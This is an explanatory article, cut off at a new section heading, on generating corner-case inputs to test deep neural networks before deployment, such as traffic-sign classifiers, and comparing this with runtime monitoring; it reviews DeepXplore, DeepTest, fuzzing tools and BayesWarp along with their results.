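# Testing deep neural networks with generated corner cases before deployment, compared with runtime monitoring

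## Why can a network with a good test score still be unsafe?

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers use such networks to find pedestrians in camera images and to read medical scans, and they usually judge a network by its score on a set of test examples. A network can score well and still fail in rare conditions that the test did not contain. Corner-case testing looks for these failures before deployment. Engineers generate unusual inputs and add the ones that produce wrong outputs to the test. Runtime monitoring deals with the remaining failures once the network is in use, through a second component that raises an alarm when the network's output looks unreliable.

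### A network that reads traffic signs

Traffic-sign recognition is a good example because the task is narrow and the mistakes are easy to picture. A camera takes an image, a detector finds the part that contains a sign, and a classifier assigns that part to a class, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50", from a fixed list. The classifier's input is three numbers for each pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue), so a crop of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers.

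These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer contains many small units. A unit multiplies some of the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple non-linear function; the result is the unit's activation. For convolutional networks, a common kind for images, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, write the activation at position (i, j) of layer l as

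$$f_{i,j}^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{m,n} W_{m,n}^{(l)}\, f_{i+m,\,j+n}^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\Big)$$

where W holds the weights, b is the constant and σ is the non-linear function. The same small grid of weights applies at every position, so a red edge produces the same response wherever in the image it appears.

The final layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The network's answer is the class with the highest number, but that number may not be the probability that the answer is right. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods, warn that networks tend to overestimate their own confidence, especially on data unlike the training data. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, built a classifier of this kind for 41 classes of Indian road sign.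 Because some class always has the highest score, the network would name one of the 41 even for a sign that belongs to none of them.

During training, a program adjusts the network's weights automatically. It feeds labelled images to the network, measures how far the class scores are from the correct label, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many passes the network usually classifies the training images well, but this procedure does not guarantee that it will classify any other image correctly. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) point out in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that an input on which the network fails may lie right among several on which it works.

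Engineers therefore hold back some of the labelled images from training and test the network on those. The classic German benchmark for this task, GTSRB, has 51,839 images in 43 classes. Zhao and his co-authors merged it with many other collections into a set of 454 classes, with 1,033,947 images for training and 233,611 for testing. They used the same split ratio within every class and kept each original photograph on the same side of the split as its altered copies, so that near-duplicates of training images could not inflate the test score. With such a careful split, the score is a good measure of how well the network recognises new images from the sources that supplied its training images.

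A test set can leave out conditions that a network will meet on the road. Earlier researchers had picked still images from night-time recordings for a benchmark, leaving out frames with severe glare or motion blur. Mishra and colleagues scored three existing systems on every frame of those recordings. Compared with their results on the still images, the systems lost roughly 20 to 30 percentage points of mAP@50, a measure of how well a system finds signs. The system that had been best on still images fell from 94.46% to 65.73%. Camera, routes and scenes were the same in both tests, so unfamiliar roads cannot explain the drop. The recordings come from a single city, and the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. A change in lighting alone can reduce a classifier's accuracy by a comparable amount. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports an experiment on the ten largest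 GTSRB classes, with dark and bright images in separate groups. Baseline classifiers reached only around 50% accuracy under the change of brightness.

### What an average conceals

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of test images, so it gives every image equal weight. If a test set of 10,000 images contains 20 cattle-crossing signs and the network gets all 20 wrong, accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. Mishra and colleagues therefore also report averages over classes, which give rare signs the same weight as common ones. YOLO-LLTS, one of the systems they compared, labelled 83.89% of the signs in the still images correctly, but its class-averaged recall (the share of signs labelled correctly in each class, averaged over the classes) was 58.13%.

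A network has few examples of rare classes to learn from, and the test provides little evidence of how well it handles them. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, the average class has about 515 test images, but some have fewer than 40. Those classes also have few training images, because every class is split between training and testing in the same ratio.

Rare conditions are harder still, because the labels usually do not record them. A test set lists which images show a stop sign. It seldom lists which ones show a stop sign against a low sun through a film of ice on the lens, so nobody can compute a separate score for that condition. Nor is there likely to be much to score. Suppose the condition occurs once in 20,000 images. The probability that a random test set of 10,000 images contains no example of it is

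$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20000}\right)^{10000} \approx e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$$

If a rare condition appears in one of every 20,000 traffic-sign images, a test set of 10,000 images has about a three in five chance of containing no example of it. If the set contains one example and the network misclassifies it, accuracy drops by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A test set would need about 60,000 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one example. A fleet of cars that together process a million sign images a day would encounter the condition about 50 times a day.

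A related piece of arithmetic limits what even a perfect test result can prove. Let p be the true failure rate. The probability of n random tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ten thousand flawless tests are thus consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. A network that failed every time in the icy condition and never otherwise would have a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, well below that bound. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million random tests without a failure. For one rare class with 40 test images, all classified correctly, the bound is about 7.5%. These bounds assume no errors, but real classifiers make mistakes on their test sets, and every mistake raises the bound.

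The arithmetic also rests on the strong assumption that the test images are independent random draws from the operational distribution, meaning the inputs that occur where people will use the system, at the frequencies they occur there. Nessler and colleagues insist on this in a position paper on European AI regulation. They add that no information about the test images may leak into training, even through what the engineers know. They therefore regard a fixed test set for certification as a fallacy, because developers sooner or later tune their networks to it. Nobody can write down the operational distribution as a formula, so they propose to define it as a procedure for collecting one random sample at a time.

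In practice developers only approximate this. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) note in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that a development team has only a sample of the distribution, that the sample may differ systematically from conditions on the road, and that the distribution shifts as sensors age and the world changes. A bound of 3/n therefore applies to the place and time of sampling, and developers have to judge how far it holds in later conditions, such as the following winter.

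### Two meanings of "corner case"

If random sampling rarely turns up the dangerous inputs, an obvious response is to search for them deliberately. Such inputs are called "corner cases", but writers use the term in two senses. Some mean an input on which the network gives an incorrect or unexpected output. Others mean an unusual combination of conditions, whatever the network does with it. Houben and colleagues found both senses in the literature and adopted the first, remarking that a corner case is not necessarily rare.

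Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, turn the wrong-behaviour sense into a set. Write DL(x) for the class that the network assigns to input x, and δ for a small change to the input, no larger than some limit ε. The corner cases are then

$$\{\,x \mid DL(x+\delta) \neq \text{label}(x)\,\},\qquad 0<|\delta|\le\varepsilon$$

A set of corner cases is meant to include inputs that the network misclassifies and inputs that it classifies correctly but so narrowly that a slight disturbance would change the result. Corner cases are like bugs in ordinary software, except that engineers fix a bug by patching the code, whereas they feed a corner case back into training.

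The rarity sense comes from engineering, where a "corner" is the region in which several variables take unusual values together. A survey, *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), describes a proposal to reserve "edge case" for one parameter at its boundary and "corner case" for a rare combination of parameters that are each within their normal range, and then concedes that the literature often uses the terms interchangeably. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to definitions by example altogether, since the examples reflect what people find difficult. One earlier work classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some commercial automated driving systems operate only in traffic jams. They propose instead that an input x with label y is a corner case when its probability under the training data is close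 to zero:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \approx 0$$

The choice of definition determines what engineers count and what qualifies as a repair. If corner cases are defined as rare inputs, engineers can collect them without running the network, but many may be harmless. The system in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) missed 0.52% of signs in clear weather, 0.34% in moderate rain and 0.27% in heavy snow. Its developers suggest that cars drive more slowly in bad weather, which gives the system more frames of each sign. In contrast, the sign reader of Mishra and colleagues did worse in rain, where it labelled 68.64% of signs correctly, than in dense urban traffic, where it labelled 75.33% correctly. The two systems were tested with different measures on different roads, so their results are not directly comparable, but they show that a network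 will not necessarily fail on a bad-weather scene.

The two definitions also differ on when a corner case has been repaired. Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, an input stops being a corner case as soon as it joins the training data. This helps a team track the coverage of its data, but it is awkward for judging whether the car is safe, because a network can train on foggy images and still misclassify them. Under the wrong-behaviour sense, a foggy image remains a corner case until the network gets it right. The drawbacks are that the list of corner cases applies to only one network, and that someone has to know the right answer for every input on it.

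For testing, the most useful definition of a corner case combines rarity and wrong behavior. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) defines corner cases as extreme or rare scenarios in which a driving system may decide wrongly. Similarly, a corner case from here on is an input, usually rare, on which the network behaves wrongly or is likely to. Practitioners seem to want more of them. In the same paper's survey, 58.90% of responses mentioned a lack of diversity in corner cases, and one respondent said that scenes such as a black animal crossing in front of a fast car in heavy fog at night were missing.

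An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose to make the network fail, often by changes too small for a person to notice, whereas a corner case can arise without an attacker. Houben and colleagues regard robustness to such attacks as more of a security issue, and robustness to weather, noise and lighting as highly relevant to safety. Random testing provides little information about attacks, as Nessler and colleagues explain, because adversarial inputs usually do not come from the operational distribution. The two categories overlap in practice, since either an attacker or a dirty lens can easily cause the network to misclassify an input that sits close to a class boundary.

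An out-of-distribution input is unlike those the network trained on. Under the combined sense of "corner case", an input can be out-of-distribution without being a corner case, and vice versa, although Schmidt and colleagues come close to equating the two. Mishra and colleagues filmed signs in unfamiliar shapes and materials, along with some types of sign that were absent from the training data. Accuracy fell to 37.05%, so the network still labelled more than a third of the signs correctly. A network can also misclassify an ordinary image that closely resembles its training data.

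### From a wrong class to a hazard

A misclassification is an output class that differs from the correct one. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car entering a junction at speed when it should stop. Abrecht and colleagues explain how one can lead to the other using terms from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even though no component has broken. A network has some weakness, perhaps because its training data contained no signs of a certain design. A triggering condition, such as the appearance of one of those signs at a junction, activates the weakness. The network then produces a wrong output, which may lead the vehicle to behave hazardously.

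A wrong output is only sometimes unsafe. In the paper's example, the unfamiliar sign requires drivers to stop. The car still stops if the network mistakes the sign for another one that requires stopping, but it drives on if the network misses the sign.

The parts of the system between the classifier and the brakes can filter out an error or prolong it. The sign reader built by Mishra and colleagues tracks each sign from frame to frame and sets a label only after the same class has appeared in at least three of the last five classified frames, with sufficient average confidence. Together with a rule that makes a label hard to change once set, this raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33%. One blurred frame therefore does little damage, but ice on the lens spoils every frame in a row, so the system can set the wrong label and keep it. Persistent conditions are therefore more worrying than their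 frequency in single images suggests.

Safety engineers commonly express risk as exposure (how often a situation occurs) multiplied by severity. Standard training and accuracy scores roughly reflect exposure through the mix of images, but they treat every mistake as equally severe. Abrecht and colleagues observe that a rare event with grave consequences can contribute as much risk as a frequent mild one. So a method that halves the number of misclassifications does not necessarily halve the risk, and it could leave the risk almost unchanged if the remaining errors are severe ones, such as those at junctions.

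### Who knows the right answer?

Counting failures requires an oracle, the testers' term for whatever decides whether an output is correct. For photographs, the oracle is usually a person, and labeling by hand takes a lot of work. Mishra and colleagues annotated 50,732 video frames by hand and went through each video frame by frame three times. A newly generated image also has no label until a person or an automated method supplies one.

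Houben and colleagues describe two substitutes for knowing the correct output. The first is to change the input in a way that should not affect the output. For example, changing an image's contrast should not change a car's steering angle, so the tester records a failure if it does. The second is to run several networks on the same input and treat disagreement as evidence that at least one of them is wrong. Neither method is fully reliable, because a strong enough change in contrast can hide a road sign, and networks with similar training data may all make the same mistake.

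The car has no oracle while it is driving. If it had a component that always gave the correct class, it could use that component instead of the network. Any check on the network during driving therefore has to rely on indirect signs of error.

### Before deployment or in operation

Engineers can deal with corner cases at design time, before deployment, when they can still test the network, retrain it or reject it, or at runtime, when the system in use has to cope with whatever arrives, often within a fraction of a second. Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, proposed one detector that would search large stores of video offline for unusual situations worth adding to the training data, and would also report such situations to the driving system as they happen. The US National Science Foundation covered both stages in a call for research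 proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). The agency reasoned that a fixed test set offers only limited assurance in unprecedented conditions, and asked for systematically generated test data and better monitoring during deployment.

The design-time remedy is to generate corner cases, usually by altering existing images until the network fails, and to add these failures to the original test images to form an augmented test set. This method deliberately gives up random sampling, so the 3/n bound no longer applies to its results. It provides evidence about conditions that a random sample of practical size would probably miss, and does so before deployment, when a failure only requires a repair. It reduces hazards if the generated failures resemble ones that would occur on the road and if the repair also works on images other than those that exposed the problem.

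A runtime monitor checks each input, or the network's response to it, and raises an alarm if it detects a problem. The alarm triggers a fallback, such as slowing down or handing control to a person. This can help even if nobody foresaw the icy lens, but the alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to work. False alarms, meaning alarms on inputs that the network handles correctly, can also be dangerous, for example if they make a car brake for no reason on a motorway.

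## How can existing inputs be changed until the network fails?

Most generators of corner cases start with a seed input, usually an image that the network classifies correctly, and alter it until the output is wrong. An image has too many pixels for random trial and error, so the generator needs a guide to which changes are worth trying. It also needs an oracle to judge the outputs automatically, so that nobody has to inspect every altered image. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) combined the two in one program, and many later tools keep its overall design but replace the guide, the oracle or both.

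### Comparing several networks

Pei and colleagues took their oracle from differential testing, a method used for ordinary software. A programmer who suspects a bug in a C compiler, for example, can give the same source code to several compilers and look for results that differ. DeepXplore similarly looks for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. In one of the paper's examples, a steering network built to an Nvidia design correctly turned left when shown an image of a bend, but turned right, into the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker copy.

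A search for disagreements alone could turn up the same mistake many times over, because a tiny change to an image that already divides the networks usually gives another image that divides them. The program therefore also tries to activate parts of the networks that earlier tests left idle. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage to measure this. A neuron (another name for a unit in a layer) counts as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. For a set of test inputs T and a set of neurons N,

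$$\text{NCov}(T)=\frac{\big|\{\,n\in N : \text{out}(n,x)>t \ \text{for at least one } x\in T\,\}\big|}{|N|}$$

where out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x. If the tests activate five of a network's eight neurons, coverage is 0.625.

Neuron coverage is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests executes. Code coverage reveals little about a network, because nearly every input passes through the same lines of code. For every network that Pei and colleagues tried, ten random test inputs executed all the lines, but neuron coverage never exceeded 34% with the threshold at 0.75. To explain why idle neurons matter, they describe a classifier with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. Few photographs contain a red nose, so a random test would seldom show how the network handles a clown. However, neuron coverage does not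 fully capture this case, because photographs of an ordinary nose and a red car would together cover both neurons without activating them at the same time.

### Climbing towards a disagreement

The search starts from a seed x that all the networks assign to the same class c. The program picks one network j at random and tries to make it abandon class c while the others stay. It also picks a neuron n that no test has activated so far. Pei and colleagues combine these aims in a joint objective, which the program tries to make as large as possible:

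$$\text{obj}(x)=\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]\;-\;\lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]\;+\;\lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

F_k(x)[c] is the softmax output of network k for class c, and f_n(x) is the activation of the idle neuron. Increasing λ₁ gives more weight to changing the answer of network j, and increasing λ₂ to coverage.

To increase the objective, the program computes its gradient, a list that gives, for each number in the input, how fast the objective rises as that number increases. It then moves the input a small step of size s in that direction:

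$$x' = x + s\,\frac{\partial\,\text{obj}}{\partial x}$$

This method is called gradient ascent. It uses the same calculus as training but changes the image instead of the network's weights. It also takes far less time than training. Training VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, can take up to seven days on one graphics card, while computing a prediction and gradient takes about 120 milliseconds per image.

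After every step, the program runs all the networks on the altered image. If network j gives a different class from the others, the program saves the image, records which neurons it activated and goes on to the next seed. Otherwise it takes another step. The whole run ends once neuron coverage reaches a level the tester set.

Two tiny models are enough to follow the arithmetic. Each receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and answers "car" when its score is positive. The scores are A = 2x₁ − x₂ and B = x₁ − x₂. At the seed (0.6, 0.5), A is 0.7 and B is 0.1, so both models answer "car". Let B be the model to push away, with λ₁ = 3 and λ₂ = 0. Using the raw scores in place of softmax outputs, the objective is

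$$A-3B=(2x_1-x_2)-3(x_1-x_2)=-x_1+2x_2$$

It rises when x₁ falls and rises twice as fast when x₂ grows, so the gradient is (−1, 2). One step of size 0.05 gives

$$(0.6,\;0.5)+0.05\,(-1,\;2)=(0.55,\;0.60)$$

At this point A is 0.5 and B is −0.05. Model A still answers "car" and model B no longer does, so the program saves the input as a disagreement.

If one of the models also contained an idle neuron with the output x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, and λ₂ were 0.5, the coverage term would change the gradient to (−0.5, 2.5). A step of the same size would then lead to (0.575, 0.625), where B would again drop to −0.05 and the idle neuron would rise from −0.4 to −0.3. The program would find the same kind of disagreement in a slightly brighter image.

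### Keeping the changes physical

If every pixel may change separately, gradient ascent can produce patterns that no camera would record. Pei and colleagues therefore modify the gradient before each step so that the change imitates a physical effect. For lighting, the program averages the gradient over all pixels and brightens or darkens the whole image by one amount, depending on the sign of the average. For an object blocking part of the lens, it changes only the pixels inside one small rectangle, which it may place anywhere. For dirt, it chooses several tiny patches and may only darken them. The program also restricts changes when it alters an Android app to fool a malware detector. It may add entries to the manifest, the file that lists the app's permissions and components, but it may not remove any, because the app could stop working.

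A constraint also limits which failures the search can find. In the two-number example, the average of the gradient (−1, 2) is positive, so a lighting step of 0.05 adds 0.05 to both numbers and gives (0.65, 0.55). A rises to 0.75 and B stays at 0.1. Further steps keep increasing the objective, but brightening can never flip B because B depends only on the difference between the two numbers. The lighting search alone would therefore find no disagreement, even though a single unconstrained step from the seed produces one.

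### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, and drew 2,000 random seeds for each run. The times below are for the step size that worked best on each dataset.

| Data | Disagreements found per network | Average time to the first one |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 827 to 1,968 | 0.19 s |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,969 to 1,996 | 1.06 s |
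| Driving video (Udacity) | 1,720 to 1,930 | 0.50 s |
| PDF files, harmless or malicious | 789 to 1,253 | 0.16 s |
| Android apps, harmless or malicious | 2,000 | 7.65 s |

The paper reports that the search found a failure within a second on average on a laptop, although it took much longer to find the first one in the Android classifiers. The photograph classifiers disagreed on some altered version of almost every seed. These networks scored well on their ordinary test sets, so the result supports the method's central claim that a directed search finds in minutes failures that a random test of ordinary size would probably miss.

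The benefit of the coverage term is less clear. In three trials on handwritten digits, switching it on raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14%. The saved images were also 7% to 30% farther from their seeds. Pei and colleagues call this distance diversity and count it as a success. But it measures how much each image changed, and two images can be far from their seeds and still expose the same weakness.

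They also used the failures to retrain the networks. The new images have no labels, so they labeled each one with the networks' majority answer. They added 100 generated images to the 60,000 original training images of three small digit classifiers and trained for another five passes. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with the same number of randomly chosen or adversarial images. The often-quoted "up to 3%" is therefore an advantage over other ways of choosing extra images. It cannot be a three-point rise over the accuracies the paper lists for these networks, which were already between 98.3% and 99.0%. The experiment also provides little evidence about larger networks or natural photographs.

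### Errors that the networks share

In the worked example, the disagreement at (0.55, 0.60) shows that one model is wrong, but not which one. B is wrong if the altered picture still shows a car, and A is wrong if the alteration has turned it into something else. With three networks, a tester can accept the majority's answer, but two networks may make the same mistake.

The method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks make. If an input of (0.3, 0.1) did not show a car, both models would still classify it as one, with scores of 0.5 and 0.2, and the program would detect no disagreement. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this limit but consider it minor, arguing that developers mostly build and train their networks independently. Their experiments only weakly support that view. The three driving networks learned from the same Udacity recordings, and the three digit networks from the same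 digits, so the networks in each group could share any gaps in their data.

Nearly identical networks cause a related problem. Pei and colleagues compared a digit classifier with a copy whose training data differed by one image, and the search found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. When the data differed by 10,000 images, the search needed about 257 steps on average to find one. So the networks have to differ enough for the search to find disagreements, and a company with one expensive network may have nothing suitable to compare it with. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) goes further and treats the need for several networks as an obstacle to testing state-of-the-art ones at all.

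### Comparing one network with itself

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, needed only one network, because they compared its outputs on two versions of the same scene. A car should steer in much the same way whether or not a light rain is falling. If f is the steering network, T is a transformation such as added rain, and ε is a tolerance, the expectation has the form

$$|f(T(x))-f(x)|\le\varepsilon$$

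Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. The review *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) categorizes such tests as a pseudo-oracle, a substitute for knowing the correct output. The rule is simpler for a classifier, because the predicted class should stay the same.

Tian and colleagues used nine transformations. To change brightness they add a constant to every pixel, and to change contrast they multiply every pixel by a constant. They shift, scale, shear or rotate the image to imitate a different camera angle or a moving object, and they blur it or overlay fog or rain. Rotation by an angle q moves the point (u, v) to

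$$(u\cos q - v\sin q,\;\; u\sin q + v\cos q)$$

The conditions were chosen based on real accidents, such as the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky.

DeepTest also uses neuron coverage, with a threshold of 0.2, but uses it to choose which combinations of transformations to try. A greedy search keeps the combinations that activate new neurons. Tian and colleagues report that combining transformations doubled neuron coverage on average compared with the manually collected test images. They tested three of the best entries in a public self-driving challenge run by the education company Udacity. Two were convolutional networks and one was a recurrent network, which also takes earlier frames into account. They report thousands of erroneous behaviours, many of which could lead to a crash.

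The number of failures reported depends on the tolerance. Suppose a network steers 3 degrees to the left on a dry road and 5 degrees to the left after the program adds rain. This 2-degree difference is a failure if the tolerance is 1 degree, but not if it is 3 degrees. With a strict tolerance, the test reports many variations too small for a passenger to notice, while with a loose one it misses gradual drift towards the edge of the lane. The right tolerance depends on the car's speed and the width of the road, which a single image is not enough to determine.

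A metamorphic test can also miss errors or attribute them to the wrong image. Model B from the example gives the same answer at every brightness, so it would pass every brightness test even if that answer were wrong. If a network is wrong on the dry seed image and right on the rainy version, the test fails even though the error is on the seed. It therefore helps to start from seeds with known labels that the network gets right.

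These tests also depend on the rule that changing the input doesn't change the correct output, which isn't always true. A left-arrow sign becomes a different sign if the program rotates it far enough, and a driver should behave differently in dense fog than in sunshine. Critics quoted in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* add that simple fog and rain filters cannot reproduce complex weather, so the filter itself may cause some failures.

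### Fuzzing: mutate, run, keep

Unlike gradient ascent, fuzzing doesn't need access to the network's weights or an objective that changes smoothly with the input. Programmers have long tested software by feeding it large numbers of slightly damaged files, and coverage-guided fuzzing improves on this by recording which files made the program do something new. To test a network, the fuzzer keeps a queue of inputs. It repeatedly takes an input from the queue, mutates it, for instance by adding blur, and runs the network on the mutated input. If the output violates the oracle, the fuzzer saves the mutated input as a failure. If the output is acceptable but the network responded in a new way, the fuzzer adds the mutated input to the queue for further mutation. It discards all other mutated inputs.

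A fuzzer can build up changes by keeping altered inputs that don't yet cause a failure. For example, adding a little fog to an image of a stop sign may leave the sign readable but produce unusual activations in the network. If the fuzzer keeps that image and later darkens it, the combination may cause a misclassification that neither fog nor darkness would have caused alone.

*TensorFuzz* (2018), by Odena and colleagues, was one of the first applications of this loop to neural networks. Its program stores the activations that each kept input produced, rather than counting covered neurons. It treats a new input as interesting if the input's activations are more than a chosen distance from every stored set, which it checks with a fast approximate search. The tool found numerical errors, unwanted behaviour in recurrent networks, and inputs on which a network disagreed with its quantized copy,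 a version that stores its numbers with less precision. Comparing a network with its quantized copy is a form of differential testing that requires no second training run, but it does not detect mistakes that both versions make.

Other tools used the same loop with a different measure of novelty. DeepHunter used neuron coverage and several finer variants of it, and its developers ran it on datasets as large as ImageNet. DLFuzz, presented in 2018 as a differential fuzzing tool, also used neuron activations to guide its mutations.

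### How well fuzzing works in 2026

A fuzzer's results depend on which input it mutates next and what it counts as a new response, two choices that the early papers examined little. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared 84 combinations of three rules for choosing inputs, seven measures of novelty and four image datasets, including GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs. The fuzzer started from the test images that each network classified correctly and applied changes such as adjusted brightness or contrast and added fog, rain or blur. Whenever the network misclassified a changed image, the fuzzer removed that image from the queue and saved it as a corner case. Each run lasted 15,000 rounds.

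The rule for choosing which input to mutate next greatly affected how many seeds led to corner cases. TensorFuzz picks from a pool of six inputs, five of them the latest additions to the queue and one from anywhere in it, so it mostly mutates descendants of a few photographs. In experiments by Vekariya and colleagues, only 6.99% of the seeds led to any corner case under this rule. DeepHunter lowers an input's probability of being chosen each time it mutates that input, down to a minimum, and 64.61% of the seeds led to corner cases. Equalized Sampling, the rule Vekariya and colleagues propose, allows about 100 mutations in total for all descendants of one seed before moving on. It reached 77.58% on average, but on house numbers photographed from the street it was hardly better than DeepHunter, at 48.82% against 48.10%.

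The measures of novelty led to similar results at very different costs. Neuron coverage required about 18.6 hours per dataset on average. A finer version divides each neuron's normal range of activation into 1,500 sections and counts how many the tests reach. It took more than two days. The fastest measure took about two hours. It uses the outputs of the network's last layer as coordinates and computes the average position of each class in the training data. A mutated image counts as new if it lies farther from the centre of its own class than the image it came from:

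$$\lVert a(x')-c_i\rVert > \lVert a(x)-c_i\rVert$$

where a(x) is the last layer's output for the parent image, a(x′) is the output for the mutated image, and c_i is the centre of the correct class. The fuzzer has to store one centre per class instead of a record for every neuron.

The fuzzing campaigns on traffic signs produced 190,984 corner cases, although the network had classified 99.69% of the original test images correctly. Vekariya and colleagues then retrained the networks on some of the corner cases and tested them on others. Across the four datasets, accuracy on the altered images rose from 2.82% to 80.36%. Most of this 77-point gain is due to the low starting accuracy, which was close to zero because the fuzzer had selected images that were misclassified. The retraining and evaluation images also came from the same seeds and the same list of transformations. The networks learned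 to handle those transformations, but we cannot tell from the experiment how they would handle real conditions such as ice on a lens.

Retraining lowered accuracy on the original test images by 0.37 points on average. The paper gives the largest loss as 2.35 points in one place and up to 3.1 in another. The true loss could be larger, because the retrained networks had learned from altered copies of the test images. The fuzzer took its seeds from the test set, and for traffic signs it could draw on 12,593 of the 12,631 images. The paper still treats the results as independent evidence that retraining does not harm ordinary performance. Zhao and his co-authors avoided this kind of leak by keeping altered copies on the same side of the split as their originals.

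All three selection rules shared this flaw, so comparing them is more informative. Networks retrained on corner cases from TensorFuzz's rule lost an average of 21.05 points of accuracy on the original test images, and 42.77 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With Equalized Sampling, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 3.42 points. Retraining on many failures generated from only a few photographs can evidently make a network less accurate.

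### Choosing each change by prediction

A fuzzer picks its mutations more or less at random, guided only by the inputs it has kept. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) presents BayesWarp, a tool that uses the results of every earlier attempt to predict which change to try next. To narrow down where to make changes, BayesWarp first computes a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each pixel influences the network's answer, and keeps the top 10% of pixels. It draws boxes around these pixels, merges nearby boxes and limits the total area to 60% of the image. It then covers this region with a grid of at most four by four cells, so the search has to choose no more than 16 brightness changes, which the program blends smoothly across the pixels.

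Next the program selects a target class, starting with the network's second choice for the seed, and tries to raise its softmax output t above the output o of the original class. Duan and colleagues describe an objective with an adaptive weight λ that shifts effort from lowering o to raising t as the search proceeds:

$$f=\lambda t-(1-\lambda)\,o,\qquad \lambda=\frac{t}{t+o}$$

Substituting λ gives (t² − o²)/(t + o) = t − o. The adaptive weight cancels out, so the objective is the target class's score minus the original class's score. This difference is negative at the seed, and once it turns positive, the network's prediction has changed.

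Running the network on every possible change would take too long, so the program uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the attempts made so far. For any untried change, the model gives an expected value μ of the objective and an uncertainty σ. The program samples 32 candidate changes and tries the one with the largest μ + σ. If one candidate has an expected value of −0.20 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has −0.30 and 0.25, their sums are −0.15 and −0.05. The program tries the second, despite its lower expected value, because its actual value may turn out much higher. Choosing changes this way keeps the search from repeating small variations on a change that already looks promising.

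Duan and colleagues compared BayesWarp with three tools that use neuron activations to guide their mutations: ADAPT, NSGen and SUNTest. Each tool started from 100 seeds and could make 10,000 mutations per seed. On ResNet50, a large photograph classifier, the version of BayesWarp with the most stable saliency maps found 5,604 failures on average, NSGen about 4,390 and ADAPT 2,843. This version found at least one failure for every seed on the two photograph datasets, but for fewer than half of the seeds on handwritten digits. It usually took less time per failure than the other tools, though on ResNet50 it needed 1.97 seconds and NSGen 1.87. Each competing tool ran on only two of the three datasets, because some depend on settings made for particular networks.

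BayesWarp found these extra failures with lower neuron coverage than its competitors. On ResNet50, its coverage was 29.7%, compared with 40.8% for NSGen. At least in this comparison, finding more failures did not require activating more neurons.

The paper also tries to measure how much each of the tool's two parts contributes. The tool found 40 to 53% fewer failures without the restriction to influential regions and 95% fewer without Bayesian optimisation, which would make Bayesian optimisation by far the more important part. However, in all six networks, the number of failures found without Bayesian optimisation equals 5% of the full tool's number to the last printed digit. Six separate random searches are very unlikely to produce the same ratio so exactly, so the 95% figure needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

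To repair each network, Duan and colleagues trained it further on 1,000 of its failures. Accuracy on the ordinary test images rose by 0.44 points for a digit classifier, 0.41 for a classifier of small photographs and 0.74 for ResNet50. These gains are much smaller than the 77 points in *FuzzInsight*, but they are easier to trust because the seeds came from the training images and the test images were not selected for being misclassified. Training on adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a standard attack program, lowered accuracy by 1.64 to 2.27 points.

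BayesWarp counts any change from the network's answer on the seed as a failure, even a switch between two similar dog breeds. It keeps searching after the first failure, so the thousands it finds from 100 seeds are bound to include many near-copies. It also cannot check whether the altered picture still shows what the seed showed. Duan and colleagues measured this afterwards with CLIP, a separate network that scores how alike two images are, with identical images scoring 1. About 71% of BayesWarp's failures scored at least 0.8 against their seeds, and 7.3% scored below 0.6, compared with 17.6 to 25.9% below 0.6 for the other tools.

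## How are generated cases kept realistic and correctly labelled?

A failure reported on a generated image is not always the network's fault. If the alteration changed what the image shows, the network's new answer may be correct, or the image may have no correct answer.

### When a 4 stops being a 4

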